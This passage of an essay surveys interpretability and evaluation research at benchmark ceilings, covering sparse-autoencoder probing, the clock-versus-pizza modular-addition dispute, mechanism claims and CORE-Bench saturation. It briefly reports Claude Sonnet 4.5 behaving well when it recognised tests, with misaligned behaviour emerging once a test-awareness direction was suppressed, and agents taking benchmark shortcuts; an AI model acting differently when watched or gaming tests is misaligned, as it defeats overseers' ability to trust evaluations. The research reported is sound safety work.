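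The paper reports that this comparison covered 60 datasets, but the percentages fit the 46 in its results table, which would mean one win, then nine, then four. That is a small sample for judging how often SAEs win. The ceiling also lowers the win rate, since an SAE probe can hardly win on the 11 datasets where logistic regression scores 1.000. Leaving those out would raise 8.7% to at most 11.4%, so most of the remaining datasets still favour the ordinary methods.

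Kantamneni and Engels (2025), in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, report that early results repeatedly looked good for SAEs, but the advantage disappeared when they worked hard on the baseline. They had wanted SAEs to outperform the baseline, which makes the negative result more credible.

The paper describes itself as one rigorous data point rather than a general critique of SAEs, and says the experiments "cannot discount SAEs' utility on other tasks". It treats probing as a stand-in for the wider usefulness of SAEs, and allows that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might help a probe only a little. More work on the SAE probes might also change the result, but the baselines should get the same amount of work.

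### Google DeepMind's decision

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test and changed its research plans afterwards. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the test in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). They wanted a task that people care about outside interpretability research, and chose to detect whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful.

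They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some containing jailbreaks, which are text added to get around a model's refusal to help. The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. It also contained harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as one to repeat a harmful text in capital letters. The team expected a probe with only a few SAE features to perform better under the shift, for much the same reason as Kantamneni and colleagues.

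An ordinary linear probe reached an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted prompts. Probes with one SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the shifted prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered the score by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on shifted prompts, to roughly 0.95. The SAE had evidently discarded information that mattered for unfamiliar prompts.

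The SAE probes lost to the baseline on this test. Because the baseline scored 0.999, they had plenty of room to do worse but almost none to do better, so no result could have shown that SAEs were superior. Smith and colleagues had allowed for this and would have counted even a near-tie as encouraging if the SAE had reached it in a different way.

The SAEs helped improve the linear probe's training data, which complicates the comparison. Early on, Smith and colleagues looked at which SAE features best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones and found one that responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. They acknowledge that the SAEs helped, and add that simpler methods might have found the same problems.

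The team stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs, partly because of results on other tasks. Other groups had reported negative results on removing knowledge from models and, in the AxBench benchmark, on steering their output. The clear successes involved narrow problems, such as preventing a model from writing regular expressions. Smith and colleagues argue that if SAEs were a large advance, it should be easier to find tasks on which they beat the baselines.

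Repeated failures are stronger evidence against a method than a single tie. But the two probing studies are less independent than they seem, because they share two authors, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, and both focus on layer 20 of Gemma 2 models and the same family of SAEs.

### The pragmatic programme

By late 2025 Nanda's team had turned this experience into a general policy. Their post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting from a goal that would make advanced AI safer and finding a measurable task on current models that tracks it. Researchers should then try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and design something more complex only after these fail. The post calls this "method minimalism", and it amounts to applying the burden-of-proof argument to the choice of research projects.

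Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The most effective direction came from the difference between two prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one despite years of work on them.

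The post also describes the team's research in 2024, when the team judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for any practical purpose. The team thinks it learned much more from tasks with a baseline.

Some readers objected to judging research by its practical results. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods have extra overhead but must compete with methods that don't, so only work that beats the baseline survives, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding.

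The post partly addresses this objection. It accepts a falsifiable prediction about a model's behaviour as a suitable task, such as the prediction that a model will stop refusing harmful requests if one particular direction is removed. A project can therefore meet the standard without a higher benchmark score. The objection still applies to work that is years away from any such prediction, where the argument for the standard depends largely on the team's preference for results within about ten years.

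### How far parsimony goes

Simplicity is a good reason to use a linear probe to detect harmful prompts of the kind Smith and colleagues tested. The linear probe takes little compute and is nearly perfect, and the SAE probes did worse. The same argument is nearly as strong for probing in general, at least for the models and SAEs that Kantamneni and colleagues examined.

SAEs may still be useful on other tasks. The preference for the simpler method depends on how much the complex one could improve results and what extra resources it needs, and both vary by task. In Holte's comparison, the one-attribute rule nearly matched C4 on the congressional votes, so using the rule there would have been reasonable. On the chess endgames, however, the rule did far worse than C4.

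The resources an SAE requires also depend on whether someone has already trained it. Training one on a large model takes a lot of compute, but researchers can download SAEs for Gemma 2, and a public website already has descriptions of many of their features. For someone studying that model, getting a first look at a dataset may take fewer resources with an SAE than with the simpler method.

Neither group claims SAEs are useless. Smith and colleagues explicitly reject that reading, and the later post calls SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery". But it recommends building a dataset and using simpler methods when researchers already know what they are looking for.

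### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, base their defence of SAEs on the distinction between tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance and tasks where the concept is the output. The negative results come from the first kind, which includes probing for a concept ("Is this person a basketball player?"), steering a model towards a topic and removing its knowledge of one. The positive results they cite come from the second kind, such as finding out what makes readers click on a headline.

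An "unknown" concept in this sense can be a familiar one, such as surprise, if the researcher doesn't know that it predicts clicks. A linear probe trained to predict clicks would give each headline a score but no reason for it. An SAE provides a list of candidate features, and the researcher can check which ones go with more clicks and read their descriptions.

Peng and colleagues also explain why SAEs lose when the concept is known. An SAE only approximates the activations, so its features contain less information than the activations do. This fits the drop of 0.048 that Smith and colleagues measured, but lost information isn't enough to explain it, because a representation that has lost some information can still be easier to learn from when there are few training examples. Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped to find this advantage.

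Some of the best evidence for the discovery argument comes from the negative studies. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed an SAE feature that responded to punctuation and separated human writing from ChatGPT's. This led them to a flaw in the dataset, which was that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Another feature seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences and conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences marked as acceptable or not. A majority vote of three language models marked about 25% of the sampled labels as wrong.

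They then showed that logistic regression could expose both problems, and concluded that SAEs weren't necessary. But in both cases the SAE had exposed the problem first. A known flaw is easier to find with a second method, so these cases don't show that someone with only logistic regression would have looked for it. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed their question marks using only linear probes, unless they had also read through the data.

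The CoLA feature also shows how a favourable comparison can mislead. The feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences with wrong labels, but the two were about equally accurate on the full set when scored against the corrected labels. The feature must therefore have been less accurate on the sentences that were labelled correctly to begin with, so it would be wrong to say that it classifies grammaticality better overall.

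Claims that SAEs help with discovery also need evidence. The features an SAE lists have to correspond to something real, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* questions whether they do by comparing SAEs with random baselines. Other methods can also produce candidates, such as asking a language model to read the headlines and suggest reasons for the clicks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment that could provide a fair comparison. Researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who did not know the goal tried to find it. If some teams had SAEs and others had only simpler tools, comparing how many in each group found the goal, and how quickly, would measure what SAEs add to discovery.

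## The view that a mechanism can be reported without a performance claim

A network that already answers every test item correctly cannot score higher, but a researcher can still study how it gets the answers. On this view, the researcher can report that mechanism without a performance claim, because the evidence comes from changing something inside the network rather than from comparing scores. Such experiments are often easiest when the network starts with a perfect score, because any error after the change must come from the change.

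### Two ways to add on a circle

The standard example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so with a modulus of 12, 10 + 3 = 1. Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small network that had learned this kind of addition. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) recounts that the network trained on only 30% of the possible input pairs and eventually got all the others right.

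In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with a modulus of 59. These were small transformers, the type of network behind language models, in which a part called attention controls how information from different inputs combines. One network had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to give both inputs equal weight. Both reached 100% accuracy, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that they used different algorithms.

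They named Nanda's algorithm the "clock". With a modulus of 12, it works as follows.

1. Place each number on a circle, 30° apart. The number 10 goes to 300° and 3 goes to 90°.
2. Add the angles. The sum is 390°, which is the same position as 30°.
3. Read off the number at that position, which is 1.

A network stores each position as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. To add angles in this form, it has to multiply coordinates of one input by coordinates of the other, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Ordinary attention can do this multiplication, but fixed attention can't.

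The "pizza" algorithm starts with the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. For a circle of radius 1, the table shows the midpoints for all six pairs of different numbers that add up to 1.

| Pair | Direction of midpoint from centre | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 2 and 11 | 15° | 0.71 |
| 3 and 10 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 4 and 9 | 195° | 0.26 |
| 5 and 8 | 195° | 0.71 |
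| 6 and 7 | 195° | 0.97 |

All six midpoints lie on one line through the centre, because 15° and 195° are opposite directions. Each sum has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. The points nearest to a given line form two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name. Both ends of a line stand for the same sum, so the network needs something like an absolute value, which its ordinary layers can easily compute.

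The pizza algorithm has a weakness when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The trained networks get around this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not on another.

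### What separated the clock from the pizza

The two algorithms predict different output scores. For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, with w the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores are

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The cosine that the clock and the pizza share equals 1 for the correct answer. The clock therefore gives every correct answer the same score, while the pizza's score depends on how far apart the inputs are. In the example with 12 numbers, the pizza's score is the distance in the table, which is 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 3 + 10.

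Zhong and colleagues checked this by measuring how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference, as a fraction of its variation over all pairs. The fraction was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. An average treats both inputs alike, whereas the clock's multiplication generally doesn't, so they also measured how similarly the output responds to small changes in each input. The similarity was 99.4% with fixed attention and 33.4% with ordinary attention.

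They then deleted all but one circle from each network. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero for pairs with certain differences, as the pizza algorithm predicts. In the ordinary network, accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs. With one circle left, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's output scores, and the clock formula about 75%. The comparison matters because someone who had tested only the clock formula might have been satisfied with 75%.

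Further experiments mixed fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched from pizza to clock, with wider networks switching at a higher share. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles at all, and the finding of two main algorithms applies to that third.

### The case that they are one algorithm

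Two papers from 2025, largely by the same researchers, dispute the finding. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both kinds of network follow one general plan, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, you can identify a number from 0 to 11 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. If both remainders are 1, the number must be 1, because the first remainder allows only 1, 4, 7 and 10, and the second allows only 1, 5 and 9.

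A prime modulus such as 59 has no such factors, so the networks would have to use approximate groups of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. Each neuron responds when the answer is in its group, and the network outputs the number with the most support. This theory predicts that the number of circles grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found that it did. They also replaced the inputs to individual neurons with the simple waves the theory describes, and the networks usually kept their accuracy.

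At this level, clock and pizza could still be two ways to carry out the same plan. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that run the same search but store their data differently. Whether the networks use "the same algorithm" then depends on how much detail the description includes.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the details match too. They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one of each kind, and examined the first-layer neurons that belong to a single circle. If the supposed clock network really added angles, the points for all input pairs should lie on the rim of a circle. Instead, the points filled a disc, as midpoints do, and looked almost identical to those from the pizza network.

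They also compared hundreds of newly trained networks by recording which input pair each neuron responded to most strongly. On their measure of distance, the two kinds of attention were about 0.02 apart, and each was 0.10 to 0.12 from a simpler network that adds its inputs directly. Even the smallest difference was statistically significant, so the two kinds of attention were nearly the same but not identical. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

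Their evidence about the first layer is persuasive, particularly because it includes the original networks. But it doesn't invalidate the earlier measurements, because Zhong and colleagues looked mainly at how the final output depends on the inputs, which did differ between the two networks. Later papers have not settled on one description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites both the two-algorithm account and the unified one, while *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (October 2026) still describes Nanda's network as using the clock.

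The networks on both sides of this dispute solve the task, so accuracy was not at issue. The researchers disagreed about the mechanism and argued from measurements of it. If they had needed a higher score to publish, neither the claim nor the challenge to it would have appeared.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

How a network reaches its score can also matter in practice, because two networks with equal scores may behave differently on other inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, using BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained it 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier, and all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

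They then tested the models on sentences with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match will predict that it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66% across runs. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best run handled word order poorly. This spread was hard to see on the original test, where two runs agreed on 93% of labels on average.

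BERT was not at the ceiling on MNLI, and the experiment did not include an analysis of the models' internals. It shows that equal scores don't establish which mechanism a model uses, but it doesn't identify that mechanism. A later paper, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), describes evidence of an internal difference. The runs that did relatively well on such sentences and the runs that relied on matching words fall into two separate regions of low error in the space of possible weights.

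### What takes the place of a higher score

A mechanism claim doesn't need a score advantage, but it does need other evidence. Take the earlier claim that a language model marks complaints along one direction and uses it when it replies. Four things would support it:

- A prediction that could fail. If the claim is right, pushing a neutral message's activations along the direction should make the model reply as if to a complaint.
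- A causal intervention. The researcher makes this change and checks the replies.
- A null control. A push of the same size in a random direction should not have the same effect. If it does, the result says little about complaints.
- A stated scope. The claim should name the model, the layer and the kinds of message that the researcher tested.

Modular addition shows why a report should state which models a mechanism applies to. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, adds within cycles such as the 12 months or 24 hours. The model first computes an ordinary base-10 sum and then converts it to a position in the cycle. It therefore doesn't use the mechanism found in small networks trained only on modular addition, which do it in one step. The paper limits its claim to Llama-3.1-8B, although other models show some of the same patterns.

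### An audit with a limited claim

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) provides all four kinds of evidence. It studies what a model does when its prompt contradicts what it learned in training, such as a prompt that says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Further training can make a model follow the prompt more often. One of the methods they tested, DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raised the rate from 58.6% to 96.4% on questions like those in its training data. They asked whether such training builds something new or strengthens what the model already had.

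They switched off each of the model's 336 attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers, to find the eight that mattered most for this behaviour. They repeated the search in models trained in six different ways, and each time at least seven of the top eight heads were the same as in the starting model.

This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the six methods had barely changed the behaviour, so there was little reason for their heads to differ. Gupta and Gupta also note that even unrelated tasks can share many heads. As a control, they ran the same search on a task that only requires recalling facts and found none of the eight heads. Removing those eight reversed the model's preferred answer on 84% of the conflicting prompts but on fewer than 1% of the recall items.

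They then computed a direction in the starting model from the average difference in activations between cases where it followed the prompt and cases where it followed its memory. The table shows how often models gave the prompt's answer when the researchers added or subtracted this direction, compared with a random direction of the same size. The last row is for a model trained on worked examples, most of which contained a conflict.

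| Model | Change | Chosen direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Added | 56.9% | 46.0% |
| After DPO | Subtracted | 42.5% | 70.1% |
| After training on conflicts | Subtracted | 26.7% | 67.2% |

The direction clearly affects the behaviour, and the random control shows that not just any push of that size would do the same. But subtracting the direction also made the models more likely to commit to neither answer (41% of items after DPO, against 27% in the comparison), so part of the drop reflects indecision. Adding the direction to the starting model recovered only 35% of DPO's gain at the largest strength that passed the checks for side effects. The existing direction therefore accounts for part of the gain, and the rest could come from other existing parts or from something new.

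Gupta and Gupta word their claim more carefully in the text of their paper than in its title. They claim "causal head sets rather than complete circuits", which means they found heads that matter but did not trace every step from prompt to answer. By "pre-existing" they mean present in the starting model, which had already gone through instruction training. They also say that stable heads and a stable direction cannot rule out new computation elsewhere.

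### A null result, reported as one

Mechanism research can also show that an internal signal adds nothing useful. *NeuroState-Bench* (Jia, 2026) uses 144 tasks to test whether AI agents keep track of what they have committed to, such as which courier is eligible for a delivery. It checks the final answer and also asks side questions about these commitments. An agent can name the right courier at the end and still get every side question wrong.

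Jia also searched two small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, for components that track grammatical agreement, and derived features from interventions on them. The plan was to use these features to predict measures taken from human data. To see whether they helped, Jia compared R², the share of variation a prediction explains, with and without them:

ΔR² = R²(other features + mechanistic features) − R²(other features)

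The average was −0.00197 on held-out data, so the mechanistic features did not improve predictions on this task. The components may still play a role inside GPT-2 or Pythia.

Jia reports a related result for the benchmark's own score, which was used to identify agents' failed tasks. The main score had an AUC of 0.847, and a version with an added neural term had 0.773. Jia reports the neural version as weaker and leaves the neural term out of the main score. However, this comparison can't isolate the neural term's effect, because the neural version also adds several other terms. An older version with some of those terms but no neural term had an AUC of 0.800, so more than half of the drop was present without the neural term.

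Jia's randomised control, which shuffled the risk values, had an AUC of 0.519, close to guessing. This shows that the score contains real information, but testing the neural term itself would require shuffling only that term. Even so, the paper claims only what its results support. It presents the benchmark as a way to measure kept commitments and does not claim that neural signals predict failure. It also reports that counting correct side answers gives an AUC of 0.859, slightly better than the main score.

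### Mechanisms that make no difference

A mechanism with no effect on anything would be of no interest, but a tie between two methods doesn't show that a mechanism has no effect. The clock and pizza networks tie at 100%, yet deleting circles from the pizza network cuts its accuracy to 32.8%. The circles have a large effect on the network's answers, although they give it no advantage over the clock network. The BERT runs had nearly the same score but very different accuracy on swapped sentences, so an account of how each one works could be useful to anyone who plans to use it on new text.

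The objection is much stronger against a component that someone has added to a system and that is active but has no effect on the output. Its activations may vary with the input, and a probe may find information in them. The pizza network contains something close to this. It has three main circles and three extra ones that suit the pairs the main circles handle badly. When Zhong and colleagues kept only the extra circles, a simple formula explained about 97% of the variation in the output scores. But the extra circles alone give 16.7% accuracy, the main ones alone 99.7%, and all six 100%.

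The extra circles therefore improve accuracy by about 0.3 points, or roughly ten of the 3,481 possible pairs. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the circles formed early in training to compensate for the weakness and later became mostly unnecessary. A researcher could describe exactly what the extra circles compute and still be wrong to present them as how the network adds.

Researchers can test a component's role by removing it from a trained network or by training another network without it, and the two tests can give conflicting results.

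| Score after removal from the trained network | Score when trained without it | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Lower | This network uses the component, and it improves the score |
| Falls | Same | This network uses the component, but others can do as well without it |
| Same | Lower | The component helps during training and is not needed afterwards |
| Same | Same | There is no sign that the component matters on this test |

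When a simple baseline already reaches the top of the benchmark, a mechanism claim usually belongs in the second row. If removing the complaint direction from a language model ruins its sorting of customer messages, the model uses that direction to do the task. But the baseline, a word counter, has no such direction and sorts the messages almost as well, so the finding gives no reason to prefer the language model.

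The last row needs some caution because networks can contain backups. If either of two components is enough for a correct answer, removing one at a time changes nothing, so a researcher has to remove both to see the effect. The test may also lack the inputs on which the component matters, just as MNLI had too few swapped sentences to separate the BERT runs. If the researcher also removes likely backups and tries other inputs but still sees no effect, they can report that the component is active, but they have no grounds for saying that it explains the result.

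## The view that a saturated benchmark can still be measured in other ways

Two methods that sort customer messages equally accurately can still differ in what they cost to run, how many labelled examples they need and whether they give the same answer when run twice on the same message. On this view, when methods tie on accuracy, the same test items may still show a difference between them on another measure.

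In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue against "retire-and-replace", their term for dropping a benchmark and building a harder one once accuracy no longer distinguishes the top systems, as happened when MMLU-Pro succeeded MMLU. Nadgir and colleagues think this loses information, because researchers can learn things by testing strong systems on a benchmark that they couldn't learn by testing weak ones.

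The case study is CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which an AI agent receives the code and data of a published paper, has to get the code running, and answers questions about the results. The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. In December 2025 the benchmark's developers published a post called *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with their own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% with Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code. After the developers corrected the grading by hand, the score with Claude Code rose to 95%, with no change to the agent.

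### Faults that only strong agents exposed

Nadgir and colleagues then went through the agents' logs, using language models to flag suspicious steps. They found errors in 15 tasks: seven had faulty grading, four were impossible, three had unclear questions and one had a wrong answer key. An agent could get the answer by a shortcut in 20 tasks, including four of the 15 with errors. One of the 20 asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's default order of colours.

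In total, 31 of the 45 tasks had a fault. The errors lowered scores and the shortcuts raised them, so the original percentages were a poor measure of how well agents reproduce papers. Earlier agents revealed few of these faults because they often got stuck on conflicting software versions before they could find a shortcut or give a correct answer that the grader rejected. That is a good reason to inspect a benchmark when it saturates, but this one needed extensive repair before anyone could go on using it.

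The repaired version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 of the original tasks, edited 15 and added ten. Of the 20 agents they ran, one (Claude Opus 4.6 with CORE-Agent) scored 100% and five missed one task, scoring 97.4%.

To show that the top five are indistinguishable, they use the discounted test size from Akhtar and colleagues, which treats the 39 tasks as about six and counts any gap under 12.4 points as a tie. That threshold is lenient, but the actual gap is 2.6 points, so the top five would still be tied if all 39 tasks were counted, which lowers the threshold to about 5 points.

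A tie among the top systems doesn't necessarily mean the benchmark is flawed. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that when the best systems perform similarly, a leaderboard's ranking becomes less reliable however good the test is, because there is less real difference between the systems to detect.

### Cost, reliability and scaffolds

The tied agents differed most clearly in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost roughly 60% less. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a study of agents on many benchmarks, reports a much larger gap, with a ninefold difference in cost alongside a two-point difference in accuracy.

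The reliability results are harder to interpret. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times and measured, among other things, how consistently each one succeeded or failed on the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines this outcome consistency as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails counts as 1, and one on which it succeeds half the time counts as 0.

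Near the ceiling, this consistency measure depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. An agent with overall accuracy a has a consistency of at least (2a − 1)², so its consistency can be anywhere from 0 to 1 at 50% accuracy but must be at least 0.88 at 97%. Nadgir and colleagues report that the most accurate agent was also the most consistent, and this lower bound explains part of that result.

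Confidence was more informative. The agents had to state their confidence after each run, and it averaged 32.1% even though they succeeded in 93% of runs. Accuracy scores alone could not have revealed this gap. Their confidence was also no better than guessing at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, though this result is less certain because each agent had only about 14 failures in 195 runs to compare with its successes.

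GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 94.9% with OpenAI's scaffold, Codex CLI, but only 51.3% with the CORE-Agent scaffold. This gap in accuracy shows that some agents still had room to improve on the benchmark, but it doesn't show that another measure is useful once accuracy is saturated.

A better example is Opus 4.5, which scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and another scaffold, OpenCode, but failed on different tasks. The outcome depended on the scaffold for 12 of the 39 tasks, and Opus 4.5 solved every task with at least one scaffold. Choosing the best scaffold for each task would therefore give 100%, but this requires knowing the results in advance, as Holte's 1R* does. These comparisons also use one run per agent, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

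### Unfamiliar fields

High scores might also reflect years of tuning agents to one kind of task. To check, Nadgir and colleagues assembled 19 tasks, 17 of them from physics, engineering and economics, and ran 12 agents that all used Codex CLI. The table shows six of them.

| Model (reasoning effort) | CORE-Bench v1.1 | Unfamiliar fields |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium) | 84.6% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium) | 87.2% | 94.7% |
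| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 94.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (medium) | 97.4% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 94.9% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 (extra high) | 97.4% | 100% |

The scores stay high, so the agents' ability doesn't seem to be limited to the original fields. The agents' ranking changes, as one would expect if most of the score differences were noise, since a single task is worth 5.3 points.

The scores may be somewhat too high. The set originally had 24 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues inspected the wrong answers of these same 12 agents, then removed five tasks as faulty and regraded one. An agent with a perfect score on the remaining 19 could have scored below 80% on the original 24. Removing faulty tasks is reasonable, but looking for them only among wrong answers can raise the scores and cannot lower them.

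### A randomised study of speed

Nadgir and colleagues tested whether an agent that nearly always succeeds on a benchmark also saves researchers time. They chose 20 new papers from machine learning and the social sciences. Five people each tried to reproduce one result from each of ten papers, five with an agent (GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI) and five without any generative AI, for a total of 50 sessions. The researchers assigned papers and conditions at random, but ensured that every paper was attempted both ways.

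Some papers are harder than others and some people are faster, so the analysis estimates a separate effect for each paper and each person:

log(duration) = constant + effect of working without the agent + paper effect + person effect

Sessions without the agent took an estimated 2.11 times as long as sessions with it, and the reported standard error implies a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 2.8. The ratio is e^0.7485, because the estimated effect of 0.7485 is on a logarithmic scale.

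Every session had a limit of three hours, which five of the 25 manual sessions reached and none of the sessions with the agent did. The limit puts a ceiling on the measured times. If a reproduction takes one hour with the agent and would take six without it, the manual time is recorded as three hours and the ratio falls from six to three. Nadgir and colleagues did not correct for this, so 2.11 is probably an underestimate. They could have used a statistical model for censored data, which would treat those five sessions as needing at least three hours, but they would have had to assume something about how much longer the sessions would have lasted.

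The effect could also have looked larger because the five participants were coauthors of the paper and knew when they were using the agent. The study also provides less evidence about collaboration than its description suggests, because in 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, a person only started the agent and it did everything else.

The evidence for a gain in speed is much better than for a gain in ability. People reproduced the target result in 18 of 25 sessions with the agent and 15 of 25 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five of the ten failed sessions without the agent ran out of time. Among the sessions that finished, the success rate was 72% with the agent and 75% without. The people who ran out of time probably had harder papers, so the similar rates don't show that the two ways of working are equally good either.

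The experiment used none of the benchmark's own tasks. It supports the argument that researchers should measure more than whether an agent gets the right answer, but it doesn't show that they can measure those other things with a saturated benchmark.

### Counting bits when two probes tie

The same problem arose several years earlier in probing research. Probes often reach similar accuracies on very different activations, and sometimes do nearly as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring both a probe's accuracy and how hard it is to reach that accuracy.

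They describe this as sending a message. Alice and Bob both have the activations for every example, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. That is close to zero bits when the probe is confident and correct, and one bit when its guess is fifty-fifty.

Bob also needs the probe. In the version called online coding, Alice sends the first block of labels without any probe. Both then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

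L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and the sum covers all later examples. Activations from which a probe learns quickly give a shorter code.

Suppose Alice sends 200 complaint labels using activations from either of two layers of a language model. For simplicity, the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

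| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Layer A: probability | Layer A: bits | Layer B: probability | Layer B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | nothing | 0.50 | 20.0 | 0.50 | 20.0 |
| 21–50 | 20 labels | 0.90 | 4.6 | 0.60 | 22.1 |
| 51–100 | 50 labels | 0.95 | 3.7 | 0.80 | 16.1 |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 0.97 | 4.4 | 0.97 | 4.4 |
| Total | | | 32.7 | | 62.6 |

After 100 labels, the two probes perform equally well, so someone who tested only the final probes would report a tie. The code for layer B is almost twice as long because its probe needed more examples to perform that well.

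Voita and Titov found such a case in ELMo, an early language model. Probes for parts of speech were about 97.5% accurate on its first layer and 97.3% on its second, and changing the random seed could reverse the order. The online code was 96 kilobits for the first layer and 115 for the second, and this difference was stable across seeds. Another version of the method, which includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights directly, gave 85 and 103 kilobits.

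The method remains in use. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) used online code lengths to study how much demographic information a text classifier retains, and *EigenNoise* (2022) used them because random baselines can rival pretrained representations on accuracy. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) are more recent examples, but they describe the method in almost identical words and are probably not independent.

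Code length doesn't always break a tie. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) measured it for a range of models that differed in quality and found that an even wider range had indistinguishable code lengths. The method also needs categorical labels, so the paper could not use it for a probe that predicts distances within a sentence's grammatical tree.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, raise the more basic problem that the ranking can depend on how many labels the researcher has. Suppose one representation contains a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time. Each label then takes about 0.47 bits to encode, however many there are. With another representation, the probe learns nothing from the first 1,000 labels and predicts perfectly afterwards, so the total stays at about 1,000 bits. The noisy copy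 has the shorter code up to roughly 2,100 labels, after which the other representation does.

Whitney and colleagues suggest that researchers first decide how small the error must be for the task to count as solved, then measure how many examples a probe needs to reach that error. If no probe reaches it, researchers can't yet rank the representations.

### Choosing the measure after the tie

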